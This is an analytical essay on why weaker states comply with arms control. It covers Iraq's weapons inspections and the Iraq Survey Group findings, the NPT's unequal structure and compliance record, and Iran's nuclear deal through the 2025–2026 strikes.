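The George W. Bush administration revived the threat of invasion in 2002. In November the Security Council passed Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in breach and demanded a new declaration of its weapons programmes. UNMOVIC, the successor to UNSCOM, entered Iraq under Blix, and ElBaradei led the IAEA's inspectors.

Iraq gave inspectors wider access than before. Baghdad ordered its staff to admit them even without Iraqi escorts. It also told staff never to use the words "nerve gas", to avoid anything that looked like a violation. American intelligence intercepted similar instructions, and in February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented them to the Security Council as proof of concealment. Iraqi officials had also cut some old facts from their new declaration, including facts they had reported years earlier, for fear that the United States would use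 them to justify war, and the omissions looked like more concealment.

In January 2003 Blix reported that Iraq had "on the whole cooperated rather well" (quoted in MERIP, *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War*, 2003), but added that it seemed not to have genuinely accepted disarmament. Inspectors found that two new types of missile exceeded the permitted range by about 30 kilometres, and Iraq began destroying one type under supervision. Amir al-Saadi, Saddam's scientific adviser, suggested ways to settle the open questions about the weapons destroyed in 1991, and Blix thought they could have worked within months.

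Probably none of this could have prevented the war. Bush said publicly in April 2002 that he had made up his mind that Saddam had to go. At a dinner in Baghdad in February 2003, Husam Amin, who handled Iraq's dealings with the inspectors, told Blix that nothing either of them did would stop the war. In March, Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country, and said privately that American troops would enter even if Saddam left. The war began on 20 March.

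### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group, which had more than 1,200 American, British and Australian staff, to look for the weapons. The group reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles. Its *Regime Strategic Intent* says that Iraq's capability was "essentially destroyed in 1991", and Coe and Vaynman conclude from the group's evidence that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Charles Duelfer, the group's head and a former UN inspector, had expected to find more, according to PBS (2004). The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report* (2004), a set of excerpts from the findings, notes that the findings confirmed what Blix had said in February 2003. American troops did recover almost 5,000 chemical munitions between 2004 and 2011, but these were left over from the 1980s and did not indicate a later programme.

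The group also concluded that Saddam meant to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended, mainly missiles and battlefield chemical weapons for use against Iran. It found no written plan and no staff assigned to make one. It inferred his intention from interviews with his lieutenants, who had themselves inferred it over years from his occasional remarks. Many of them faced prosecution, and the group warned that some blamed people who were dead or out of reach. The finding is plausible because Saddam believed that chemical weapons had saved him from Iran, but it is much less certain than the finding that the weapons were gone.

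Iraq's conduct between 1998 and 2002 may be the most informative part of the record, because no inspectors were in the country and illegal oil sales and kickbacks were bringing in large sums. Braut-Hegghammer reports that when scientists proposed new biological weapons work, the government refused because it would break UN resolutions and invite punishment. Resolution 687 allowed work on missiles with ranges up to 150 kilometres, and Iraq fielded some that slightly exceeded the limit. It also drew up designs with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, but none reached production. Iraq therefore exceeded the limit on a permitted activity but kept to the total bans.

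### Why Iraq did not simply prove it

The most widespread explanation after the war was that Saddam wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think he might still have the weapons. Inspectors had suggested something similar in 1992. Pauly finds no new evidence for it in the captured Iraqi records, and the political scientist Gregory Koblentz argues that Saddam's fear for his own safety better explains the obstruction of the late 1990s.

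Coe and Vaynman build on Koblentz's research. Nearly all the blocked visits they discuss were to sites connected with the regime's security, and in captured recordings Saddam's officials worry that the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. They conclude that the transparency–security trade-off was so severe that no agreement could satisfy both sides. They argue that without this trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspection and there would have been no war.

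Their evidence is strong for the palaces and security offices in 1996–98, but it does not explain the nuclear convoy or the missing records of 1991, which had little to do with Saddam's bodyguards. They also say that enough inspectors could have satisfied the United States, and point out that the Survey Group searched the whole country at modest cost. But the Survey Group worked under an occupation, after Saddam's government had fallen. The United States had also said in 1997 that proof of disarmament would not end sanctions, so access alone might not have secured a deal.

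In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) puts more weight on the dilemma facing a state that has already cheated. New admissions made an end to sanctions less likely, but continued denial also kept them in place. Some secrets were also crimes, including tests of biological weapons on political prisoners, and senior officials talked among themselves about the Nuremberg trials.

The government could not always control its staff. In early 2003 officials spent hours pleading with subordinates to cooperate, and some still refused. Scientists had hidden valuable documents such as centrifuge designs, some in their gardens, because they hoped to profit from them or expected the regime to fall. Some of Saddam's ministers did not believe him when he said Iraq had no banned weapons, and he repeatedly asked them to confirm that no programme was running. This evidence undercuts the common view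 that every act of obstruction came from the top. Pauly objects that this account puts too much blame on Iraqi disorder, since the states pressing Iraq gave it little reason to think that honesty would be rewarded.

The recordings from 1998 give good support to Pauly's explanation that Iraq stopped complying once it doubted that sanctions would ever end. Shortly before the final break with UNSCOM, Saddam told colleagues that Iraq had met 95 per cent of the demands in three years and might spend ten more on the remaining 5 per cent without result. He added that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw". That remark has some value as evidence because he made it in private to people who might have known otherwise. Albright's speech probably mattered more than the Iraq Liberation Act, which Congress passed two months after Iraq stopped cooperating.

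Pauly says less about the UN's Oil-for-Food programme, which began in late 1996 and let Iraq sell oil to buy civilian goods. The government learned to exploit it. The Survey Group calls the programme a turning point and estimates that Iraq earned more than $11 billion outside the permitted channels before the invasion. It thinks sanctions were close to collapse by the end of 1999. By 1998, then, Saddam had less need of the reward for complying, as well as less reason to believe he would get it.

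The three explanations overlap, but each covers some episodes better than others. The table gives a rough judgement of how well they fit.

| Episode | Inspection endangered the regime | Iraq could not safely admit past cheating | Iraq doubted that sanctions would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding nuclear equipment, 1991 | Weak fit | Partial: Iraq also wanted to keep its options | Weak: leaders expected quick relief |
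| Secret destruction, 1991 | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Disclosures after Kamil fled, 1995 | Weak | Strong: the secrets were already out | Weak: Iraq still hoped for relief |
| Obstruction at palaces and security offices, 1996–98 | Strong | Partial | Partial: less reason to accept the danger |
| End of cooperation, 1998 | Partial | Weak | Strong |
| Return of inspectors, 2002 | Weak | Weak | Weak |

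None of these accounts explains why Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002, and Pauly concedes that his theory fails in this case. Sanctions relief was no more likely than in 1998, and the danger from spies was, if anything, greater. The obvious difference is that the United States was now threatening to invade. This stronger threat got the inspectors back in, as the view that weaker states comply better would predict.

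### Disarmed but not believed

Iraq is the strongest evidence so far that overwhelming inequality can make a weak state disarm. It gave up chemical weapons that it thought had saved it from defeat, and a nuclear programme that might have produced a bomb within a few years. It did not restart either during the four years without inspectors. Poverty was part of the reason, but the government still found money for missiles. The Survey Group attributes Iraq's restraint to the risk that a new weapons programme could undo Saddam's progress in wearing down the sanctions. On this account, Iraq held back both because it feared punishment and because it hoped the sanctions would soon end.

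The same inequality did not help convince the United States that Iraq had disarmed. Iraq made most of its important admissions only after inspectors or a defector had produced the evidence, and got little credit for them. American intelligence concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that the programmes continued, but Coe and Vaynman note that these conclusions rested almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq was known to be good at concealment, analysts were not surprised to find nothing. Opponents of the war were not much better informed. A pre-war Arms Control Association article argued for inspections and tighter border controls instead of an invasion, but still described it as likely that Saddam was rebuilding some programmes.

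The power gap also made it easier for the United States to act on a mistake. Britain had let German rearmament pass in 1933 despite good evidence, while the United States in 2003 had no direct proof against Iraq but expected to win easily. A weaker state is therefore at greater risk of being punished on a false alarm. In January 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, still hoped that a serious enough threat would change Saddam's mind. By then Iraq had almost nothing left to surrender except a few missiles, and the United States no longer believed its denials.

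## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: two classes of member

Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons long before its defeat in 1991. It was an early member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Almost every country has since made the same promise, usually in peacetime and with no foreign army at its border. The treaty is openly unequal, but most of the states given the worse terms chose to sign.

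The treaty has 191 members in two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five may keep their weapons, and the other 186 members may not have any. The division does not exactly follow power, since Germany and Japan have larger economies than France or Russia.

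### What each class promised

Under Article II, each of the 186 non-nuclear-weapon states promises not to make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them. The article does not define "making", so governments still argue about how much research a state may do before it breaks the rule.

Article III obliges the same states to accept safeguards, which are inspections by the IAEA. A state declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors check that none has gone missing. Its safeguards agreement should be in force within eighteen months of joining. The five have no such duty, although they have voluntarily opened some plants to inspectors, according to Kaplow's *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* (2014). Iraq showed how much a state could hide from inspectors who saw only what it had declared. Since 1997 the IAEA has therefore asked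 members to accept an optional Additional Protocol that lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples.

Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and encourages trade in the technology. The drafters meant this as a reward for giving up weapons, but the machines that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. Kaplow concludes in a later book, *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), that membership makes a state better able to build a weapon quickly if it decides to.

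Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it explains which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. A state could in principle learn the technology as a member, then leave and build a weapon. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that only North Korea has left. Article X also gave the treaty a first term of 25 years. Kaplow's paper explains that this partly answered a worry that the five would have little reason to disarm once everyone else had signed. When the members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, the 186 gave up the leverage that the time limit had given them.

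The five nuclear-weapon states promised less than the other members. Article I bars them from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping other states to build them. Article VI commits every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, though only states with nuclear weapons have much to negotiate about. Argentina, which did not join until 1995, called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", a phrase quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

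The treaty may be held together by a promise that the 186 made to one another, rather than by the exchange between the two classes. *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, argues that this promise is the core of the treaty. Each state gives up the bomb because it expects its neighbours to do the same, and the negotiators added the clauses on nuclear energy and disarmament later. In 1962 the UN secretary-general asked governments under what conditions they would give up the right to nuclear weapons, and most of the 62 that replied said they would do so only if their neighbours did too. On this view, the treaty is unequal between the two classes, but states comply mainly because of the equal promise within the larger one.

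### Six findings in more than fifty years

The IAEA's Board of Governors, which consists of 35 governments, decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. It has formally found six states in non-compliance.

| State | Year of finding | What the state had done |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Ran a secret enrichment programme |
| Romania | 1992 | Secretly separated a little plutonium under its communist government, as its next government reported |
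| North Korea | 1993 | Refused inspectors access to two suspected waste sites |
| Libya | 2004 | Ran a secret enrichment programme, which it then disclosed |
| Iran | 2005 and 2025 | Hid enrichment work for almost two decades, and later failed to explain undeclared material |
| Syria | 2011 | Very probably built a secret reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007 |

Six states out of 186 is about 3 per cent, a very good record for an agreement this unequal. But the count leaves out some violations because it relies on the Board's findings, which are political decisions and concern the safeguards agreement, not the promise in Article II. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, and had separated some plutonium in the early 1980s. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. South Korea had cooperated and the amounts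 were very small, but it was also an American ally. Mian (2003) had argued in *The American Problem* that Washington's response to a violation depends less on how serious it is than on American interests in the region.

Kaplow instead counts any non-nuclear member with an active weapons programme as a violator. Apart from the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, 16 states have had such a programme since 1968, and nine of them were NPT members at some point while it was active. That raises the violation rate to about 5 per cent. Kaplow's violators include South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s, although the IAEA Board made no finding against either.

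The record looks far worse if we count every breach of Article III. In 1995 only 55 per cent of members had the required safeguards agreement in force, and in 2010 only 87 per cent did. Most of the latecomers probably had nothing worth inspecting, and nobody punished them. States with very little nuclear material could also sign a small quantities protocol that excused them from most inspections. Until 2005 the IAEA could not check whether a state qualified, though Kaplow knows of none that used the loophole to hide weapons work. Much of the good record therefore comes from countries that nobody had reason to watch closely.

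No comparable count of findings exists for the five nuclear-weapon states. The Loop's *Nuclear future*, a political science commentary, contrasts the extensive monitoring of non-proliferation with the treatment of disarmament. The IAEA has no authority to judge Article VI, and the conferences that review the treaty decide by consensus, so any of the five can block criticism of itself. Since nobody is in a position to make a finding against them, the absence of findings does not show that they comply.

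### Have the five kept Article VI?

Mian, a physicist at Princeton, opens his case against the United States with the story of a captured pirate who tells Alexander the Great that he is called a thief only because he has one small ship, while Alexander does the same with a navy and is called an emperor. Mian argues that the strongest state's non-compliance far exceeds anything a small state could attempt, and that the strongest state also decides whose violations matter. Some of the conduct he cites broke no treaty, such as the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. His complaint about Article VI is stronger, because the five nuclear-weapon states have had more than half a century to negotiate disarmament.

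The usual reply is that Article VI requires very little. States must negotiate in good faith, but the article sets no limit on warheads and no deadline beyond "at an early date". In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must also bring those negotiations to a conclusion, but its opinion was not binding.

Defenders of the five also point to cuts in their arsenals. The world had nearly 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty took effect, about 70,000 in the mid-1980s and roughly 12,000 now, so the five can fairly say that most of the weapons are gone. But the total rose for the treaty's first sixteen years, and the cuts came when the Cold War was ending and the United States and the Soviet Union no longer wanted such large forces. The selection effect applies to strong states too, since they may have made the cuts without the treaty. The cuts are therefore weak evidence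 that Article VI restrained them.

The defence has become harder since February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired. China is expanding its arsenal quickly, and France has announced a modest increase. The United States has proposed talks among all five, but Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that China regards this as an attempt to shift the main burden away from the United States as the country with the largest arsenal, though by most counts Russia's is slightly larger. At that conference the five would not accept a sentence calling on them to "negotiate" on disarmament with "urgency", although Article VI already obliges them to negotiate. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*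 (2026) quotes the weaker wording they preferred, which refers to "constructive dialogue" that might eventually help. It is difficult to call this good faith, even on a generous reading of Article VI.

The weaker class has thus kept its promises better than the stronger one. This does not show that weakness was the reason, because Article II is precise and comes with inspectors, while Article VI, which the stronger states also helped write, is vague and has none.

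### Does membership change what states do?

The selection effect could explain the low rate of cheating among members, but CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes how hard this is to test. One government may sign gladly because it never wanted nuclear weapons, while another wants them but signs under pressure from its allies. A third may regret that its predecessor signed but fear that leaving would reveal its plans. All three have reason to claim that they never wanted a bomb, so they look alike in the data. Of thirteen earlier statistical studies, six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

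Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each state was to join the treaty in a given year, matched members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. The estimated chance that a state was pursuing them in any one year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it.

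That finding is the best available evidence that the treaty restrains its members. A test for hidden differences between members and non-members found that such a difference would have to be quite large to reverse the result. But a government's private wish for a bomb could be that large, and governments hide it. Historians also disagree about when many programmes began and ended, and there were so few programmes that recoding one or two can change a finding. Since hardly any states remain outside the treaty, the matched non-members must come mostly from its early decades. The study also compares members with non-members, so it cannot show whether weaker members comply better than stronger ones, or why.

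Kaplow asks why some members cheat when others don't. The theory is that a state will give up the bomb only if enough others do, and that it judges this from the treaty's recent record. Kaplow tests the theory on more than 5,000 observations, each covering one non-nuclear member in one year between 1968 and 2010. The main measure is the change in the number of violators over the previous three years. Each additional violator on this measure goes with roughly double the odds that a member is pursuing a weapon, after controls for wars, rivals' programmes, alliances and access to nuclear technology.

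The effect hardly matters for most members because their risk of cheating is close to zero. For the few whose circumstances resemble those of past violators, a shift from a slightly good record to a slightly bad one raises the probability of pursuing nuclear weapons by about 25 percentage points. The record also matters only where members can see it. It had no significant effect when fewer than about a quarter of members had accepted full inspections.

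This fits what happened in the 1990s, when South Africa gave up its bombs and joined, and no country started a new weapons programme. But the Cold War had also ended, which changed many states' calculations at once. The trend also appears to be a single figure for the whole membership. If so, a state that starts a programme worsens the record that is supposed to explain its behaviour, and with only nine violators in the data this could inflate the result. Secrecy could also affect the result, because governments cannot react to programmes they don't know about. Kaplow reran the analysis assuming that poorer states, or those without a nuclear-armed ally, learned of a programme only after five years, and the result held.

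Kaplow's *Compliance* (2022), a chapter of *Signing Away the Bomb*, makes the same argument with further tests and a study of Japan. If the argument is right, members watch one another more closely than they watch the five nuclear-weapon states. That would help explain why slow progress on disarmament has hurt compliance so little.

### Allies as enforcers

*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2026) points out that neither the treaty nor the IAEA can enforce the rules. That has left enforcement to strong states, mainly the United States.

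Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of American sanctions has deterred countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes, so the apparently poor record of sanctions in stopping programmes is misleading. From the late 1970s, laws passed by Congress made this threat credible, so governments that relied on American trade or protection never started. Only inward-looking regimes with little to lose went ahead, and sanctions failed against them. Miller supports this with data on countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions episodes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile of the author, *Nicholas Miller*.

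Kaplow's data include more than the couple of programmes the profile counts. North Korea, Romania and Yugoslavia began programmes in the 1980s, and Syria began one in 2001. But none of the four relied on the United States for its defence, so they are consistent with Miller's argument. It is harder to separate the effect of the sanctions laws from that of everything else that changed after the mid-1970s, including tighter controls on nuclear exports and the treaty's growing membership.

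Miller's argument supports only part of the claim that weaker states comply better. The threat of American sanctions worked on states that depended on the United States, but a state can be very weak without depending on it. North Korea has a far smaller economy than South Korea, yet sanctions could hurt it much less.

Coe and Vaynman extend the point to both sides of the Cold War in a 2015 article, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. They treat the treaty as the product of cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, which enforced the ban together, even on their own allies. An ally that wanted the bomb might have defied its protector if the other superpower had been willing to help, but if both refused, it had no other source of help. Each superpower also had its own reason to restrain its allies, since an ally with nuclear weapons needs a protector less.

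There is good evidence for this cooperation. In the treaty's early years both superpowers pressed their client states to sign, and the United States made South Korea and Taiwan stop nuclear weapons work they had already begun. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that the superpowers worked together to secure agreement at the 1985 review conference, when their arsenals were near their peak. Washington dealt with South Korea and Taiwan privately, so the theory also explains why the formal count missed them in the 1970s.

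The cooperation had limits. Romania, a Soviet ally, separated its plutonium anyway. In the 1980s the United States kept sending aid to Pakistan, which was outside the treaty and working on a bomb, because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. SWP thinks the cooperation is now weakening further, because Russia and China are less willing to enforce the rules against North Korea and Iran, which have become valued partners. *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony* (Shaw 2022) reviews a book by Rebecca Davis Gibbons that gives the United States most of the credit for building and maintaining the system. If Gibbons is right, compliance depends on how much effort the strongest state makes, not just on the power gap.

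### Fear, protection or lack of interest

Lack of interest accounts for most of the treaty's record. SWP estimates that a little over 20 states have considered acquiring nuclear weapons since 1970. Even if all of them were members, about nine-tenths of the 186 non-nuclear members never seriously considered it. Many could not have built a bomb, and others had no enemy who would have made one useful. *Three Strikes* (2026), from NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, credits the treaty and the arrangements around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. That claim is reasonable for the countries that could have built a bomb but unlikely to be true of the rest.

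Among the states that did consider a bomb, protection by an ally seems to matter a great deal. But in Kaplow's models, a member with a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state has at least ten times the odds of pursuing a weapon. This is probably because threatened countries are the ones that look for protectors, and the same threat makes them want a bomb. South Korea, for example, had an American alliance because it faced North Korea. The figure therefore does not show that alliances encourage cheating, but it does show that an alliance alone has not removed the temptation.

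Japan's case shows how protection and pressure can work together. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, led Tokyo to set up several secret commissions on whether to build nuclear weapons. In 1974 defence officials argued that if Japan had the ability to build a bomb, the United States would offer a stronger guarantee to stop it from doing so. Japan ratified the treaty in 1976 and stayed under American protection. A defence policy study in 1994–95 again concluded that nuclear weapons would not serve Japan's interests. Japan was much weaker than the United States, but it could bargain over what it received in return for its restraint, which Germany could not do in 1919.

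Fear of attack or sanctions by an enemy explains less about compliance than one might expect. The six states in the Board's findings had more reason than most to fear punishment but began their violations anyway, though fear may have limited how far some of them went. Fear of losing a friend's support seems to have been more effective, because the friend could more easily detect a secret programme and could respond without a war. Among the 186, the richest and most capable members have mostly been American allies that complied, while the violators were generally poorer and had weaker ties to a protector. This is the opposite of what we would expect if weakness alone produced compliance.

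Protection and fear also do not explain the restraint of neutral countries such as Sweden, which had no defence pact with a nuclear power and gave up its weapons work around the time the treaty took effect. Kaplow finds that democracies were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, which may be part of the explanation. Kaplow's *Membership* (2022) argues from the cases of Switzerland and Australia that states joined the treaty once they were confident others would comply.

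### Where the resentment goes

Resentment of the two classes has lasted as long as the treaty, but it has mostly led states to ask for more disarmament. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possessing, using or hosting them. It took effect in January 2021 and has more than 70 members. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all of their allies boycotted the talks. The ban treaty's supporters were angry that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states had not disarmed, and responded by accepting a further limit on themselves. Some critics fear that the new treaty will draw attention away from IAEA inspections, but its members have not used it as an excuse to drop them.

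The other outlet is the review conference, which normally meets every five years. It has now failed to agree on a final document three times in a row, which had never happened before. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia, which it was occupying. The third failure came in New York on 22 May 2026, after almost four weeks of talks. The United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran refused to let the document single it out. Iran also wanted the conference to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, withdrew the draft without putting it to the members.

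These failures are poor evidence that weaker states are rebelling. A nuclear-armed state was responsible for the first two, and the third came from a dispute between one such state and a country it had just attacked. Most of the 186 were ready to accept a text that gave them very little. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was removed from the draft during the talks, including criticism of countries expanding their arsenals. The draft also lost a sentence stating that the treaty's indefinite extension did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. The 186 had given up leverage by agreeing to that extension in 1995.

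Six countries that campaign for disarmament, among them Ireland, Brazil and South Africa, complained afterwards that the five nuclear-weapon states had been less flexible than everyone else. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, warned the five not to assume that other states would keep their promises if the five did not keep their own, though so far the other states have kept theirs. SWP notes that delegations stressed the treaty's importance in their closing speeches, and nobody threatened a mass withdrawal.

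The governments now debating a bomb of their own are mostly American allies, and SWP observes that they are not the ones that complain loudest about the treaty's inequality. Politicians in Poland, Finland, Sweden and Germany have asked whether their countries might need nuclear options that do not depend on the United States, because they fear Russia and doubt American protection. Ukraine's experience has added to both concerns. It gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory and joined the NPT, and in return Russia promised in 1994 to respect its borders, but Russia broke that promise. If resentment of unequal terms were the main threat to compliance, we would expect critics of those terms, such as Ireland or Mexico, to be the most tempted to build a bomb.

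Public debate has gone furthest in South Korea. For several years, opinion polls have found about seven in ten South Koreans in favour of building nuclear weapons. The United States has tried to keep South Korea satisfied without a bomb by letting it enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel for civilian purposes, and build nuclear-powered submarines. SWP points out that these activities would shorten the time South Korea needed to make a warhead, though none of them involves designing one. Kaplow's *Conclusion* (2022) warns that doubts about the treaty's strength could push a state in this position to build a bomb.

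SWP knows of no American ally that has decided to take it. Support among South Koreans also falls when pollsters mention sanctions or the loss of the American alliance, as Miller's argument would predict. But the threat to withdraw protection works only while the ally still believes in it. Miller (2019) already proposed ways to keep sanctions useful against proliferation in the future.

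## Iran, Libya and North Korea: what followed compliance and breakout

Unlike South Korea and Japan, Iran has no American protection to put at risk by building a bomb. It joined the NPT in 1970 but hid enrichment work for almost two decades, until an exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002. The IAEA and Western governments think that Iran also ran an organised weapons programme until 2003, which Iran denies. Since then, other states have tried sanctions, a negotiated deal, sanctions again and then bombing. Iran was much the weaker side throughout, so the power gap alone cannot explain its changes in behaviour.

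### The deal of 2015

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The terms were unequal because only Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work. In return, the others lifted their nuclear-related sanctions, which had roughly halved Iran's oil exports.

- For ten years it would enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of an old design. It had about 19,000 installed.
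- For fifteen years it would enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent, a level suited to power stations. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent.
- For fifteen years it would keep no more than 202.8 kilograms of enriched uranium, a cut of about 98 per cent.
- It would remove the core of a reactor at Arak that could have made plutonium for bombs, and fill it with concrete.

American officials estimated that Iran could previously have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months. Under the deal it would need about a year, giving other governments time to react.

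The IAEA could monitor every stage of Iran's nuclear program, from uranium mines to the workshops that made centrifuge parts. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a commission of the parties could order it to comply within 24 days, and the Western members could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Any of the major powers could also restore UN sanctions without facing a veto.

The rewards were more definite than those Iraq had received in 1991. The Security Council resolution on the deal, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, provided that earlier UN measures would end once the IAEA reported that Iran had done its part. Relief from American sanctions was less secure. Most of Congress opposed the deal, so President Barack Obama suspended the sanctions with waivers that a later president could stop renewing.

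### Compliance, then an American exit

The IAEA confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had taken the first steps required by the nuclear deal, and for more than three years it reported each quarter that Iran was within the limits on uranium enrichment and stockpiles. Iran twice exceeded the 130-tonne limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, by less than a tonne, and then shipped the excess abroad. The Trump administration told Congress twice in 2017 that Iran was complying.

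The limits were demanding, so the selection effect cannot explain much of this compliance. But the deal was temporary, and a patient government might have kept it so that it could legally build a larger programme later. Iran also refused to explain its past weapons work while it kept the new limits, much like Iraq, which had feared that each admission would bring new punishment. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of Iran's past work from Tehran, and the next year inspectors found traces of processed uranium at a warehouse that Iran had never declared.

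Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. He objected that its limits would expire and that it ignored Iran's missiles and support for armed groups abroad. The sanctions he restored also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran. European governments opposed the withdrawal but could not persuade their companies to stay. Iran lost most of its oil exports.

Iran nevertheless kept to the limits for another year. In May 2019 President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would reduce its compliance in steps and reverse them if the remaining parties delivered the promised trade.

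| Date | Enriched uranium (kg) | Highest enrichment | Stock at 60% (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit under the deal | 203 | 3.67% | 0 |
| Early July 2019 | 205 | 4.5% | 0 |
| November 2020 | 2,443 | 4.5% | 0 |
| February 2021 | 2,968 | 20% | 0 |
| November 2024 | 6,604 | 60% | 182 |
| 13 June 2025 | 9,875 | 60% | 441 |

The last row comes from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran's total stock had reached almost fifty times the limit. No other state without nuclear weapons was enriching to 60 per cent, and Iran had no convincing civilian need for it.

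Iran complied while it was rewarded and openly broke the limits after it lost the reward, even though the United States had increased the punishment. Defenders of Trump's policy reply that Iran made its most dangerous advances after he left office in January 2021, when it had less to fear. That is partly right, since Iran did not enrich above 4.5 per cent until the last weeks of his term. But parliament ordered the move to 20 per cent in December 2020, days after an attack near Tehran killed Iran's leading nuclear weapons scientist, and Iran began enriching to 60 per cent the following April, days after sabotage at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel for the killing and the sabotage. Iran also produced more than half of its 60 per cent stock after November 2024, when Trump had won re-election and Iran had good reason to expect more pressure.

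The Biden administration tried to restore the deal. Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it again, which Biden had no power to give, and the talks failed in 2022. Meanwhile, in February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which had given inspectors access to more places. It also stopped applying a rule that requires early notice of new nuclear plants. The IAEA regards that rule as binding whatever happened to the 2015 deal, so Iran's complaint against Washington does not excuse this breach.

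### Two attacks during negotiations

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations for the attack in November 2024, so the board's finding may not have prompted it, despite the timing.

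According to Al-Monitor (2026), the finding concerned Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, some of which could date from before 2003. Israel said that Iran was close to a bomb. American intelligence chiefs had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one, though its uranium stock was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. If they were right, the attack was preventive, not pre-emptive.

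American and Iranian negotiators had planned to meet on 15 June, two days after the bombing began. In 2026 they held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, which the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, attended to advise on inspection. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials.

Iran responded by attacking Israel and American bases and by closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. On 17 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. American officials who read out the draft said it required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The draft would waive sanctions rather than permanently end them, so Iran would again depend on an American president's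 willingness to renew the waivers. The ceasefire broke down on 8 July, after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait, and the memorandum's nuclear terms remain unfulfilled.

### Inspectors and the missing uranium

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The bombing therefore cut Iran's capacity to enrich, which sanctions had failed to do. But Iran has since refused to say where its highly enriched uranium is, and the IAEA cannot say how much remains. Grossi estimates that the 441 kilograms, if enriched further, would be enough for as many as ten bombs.

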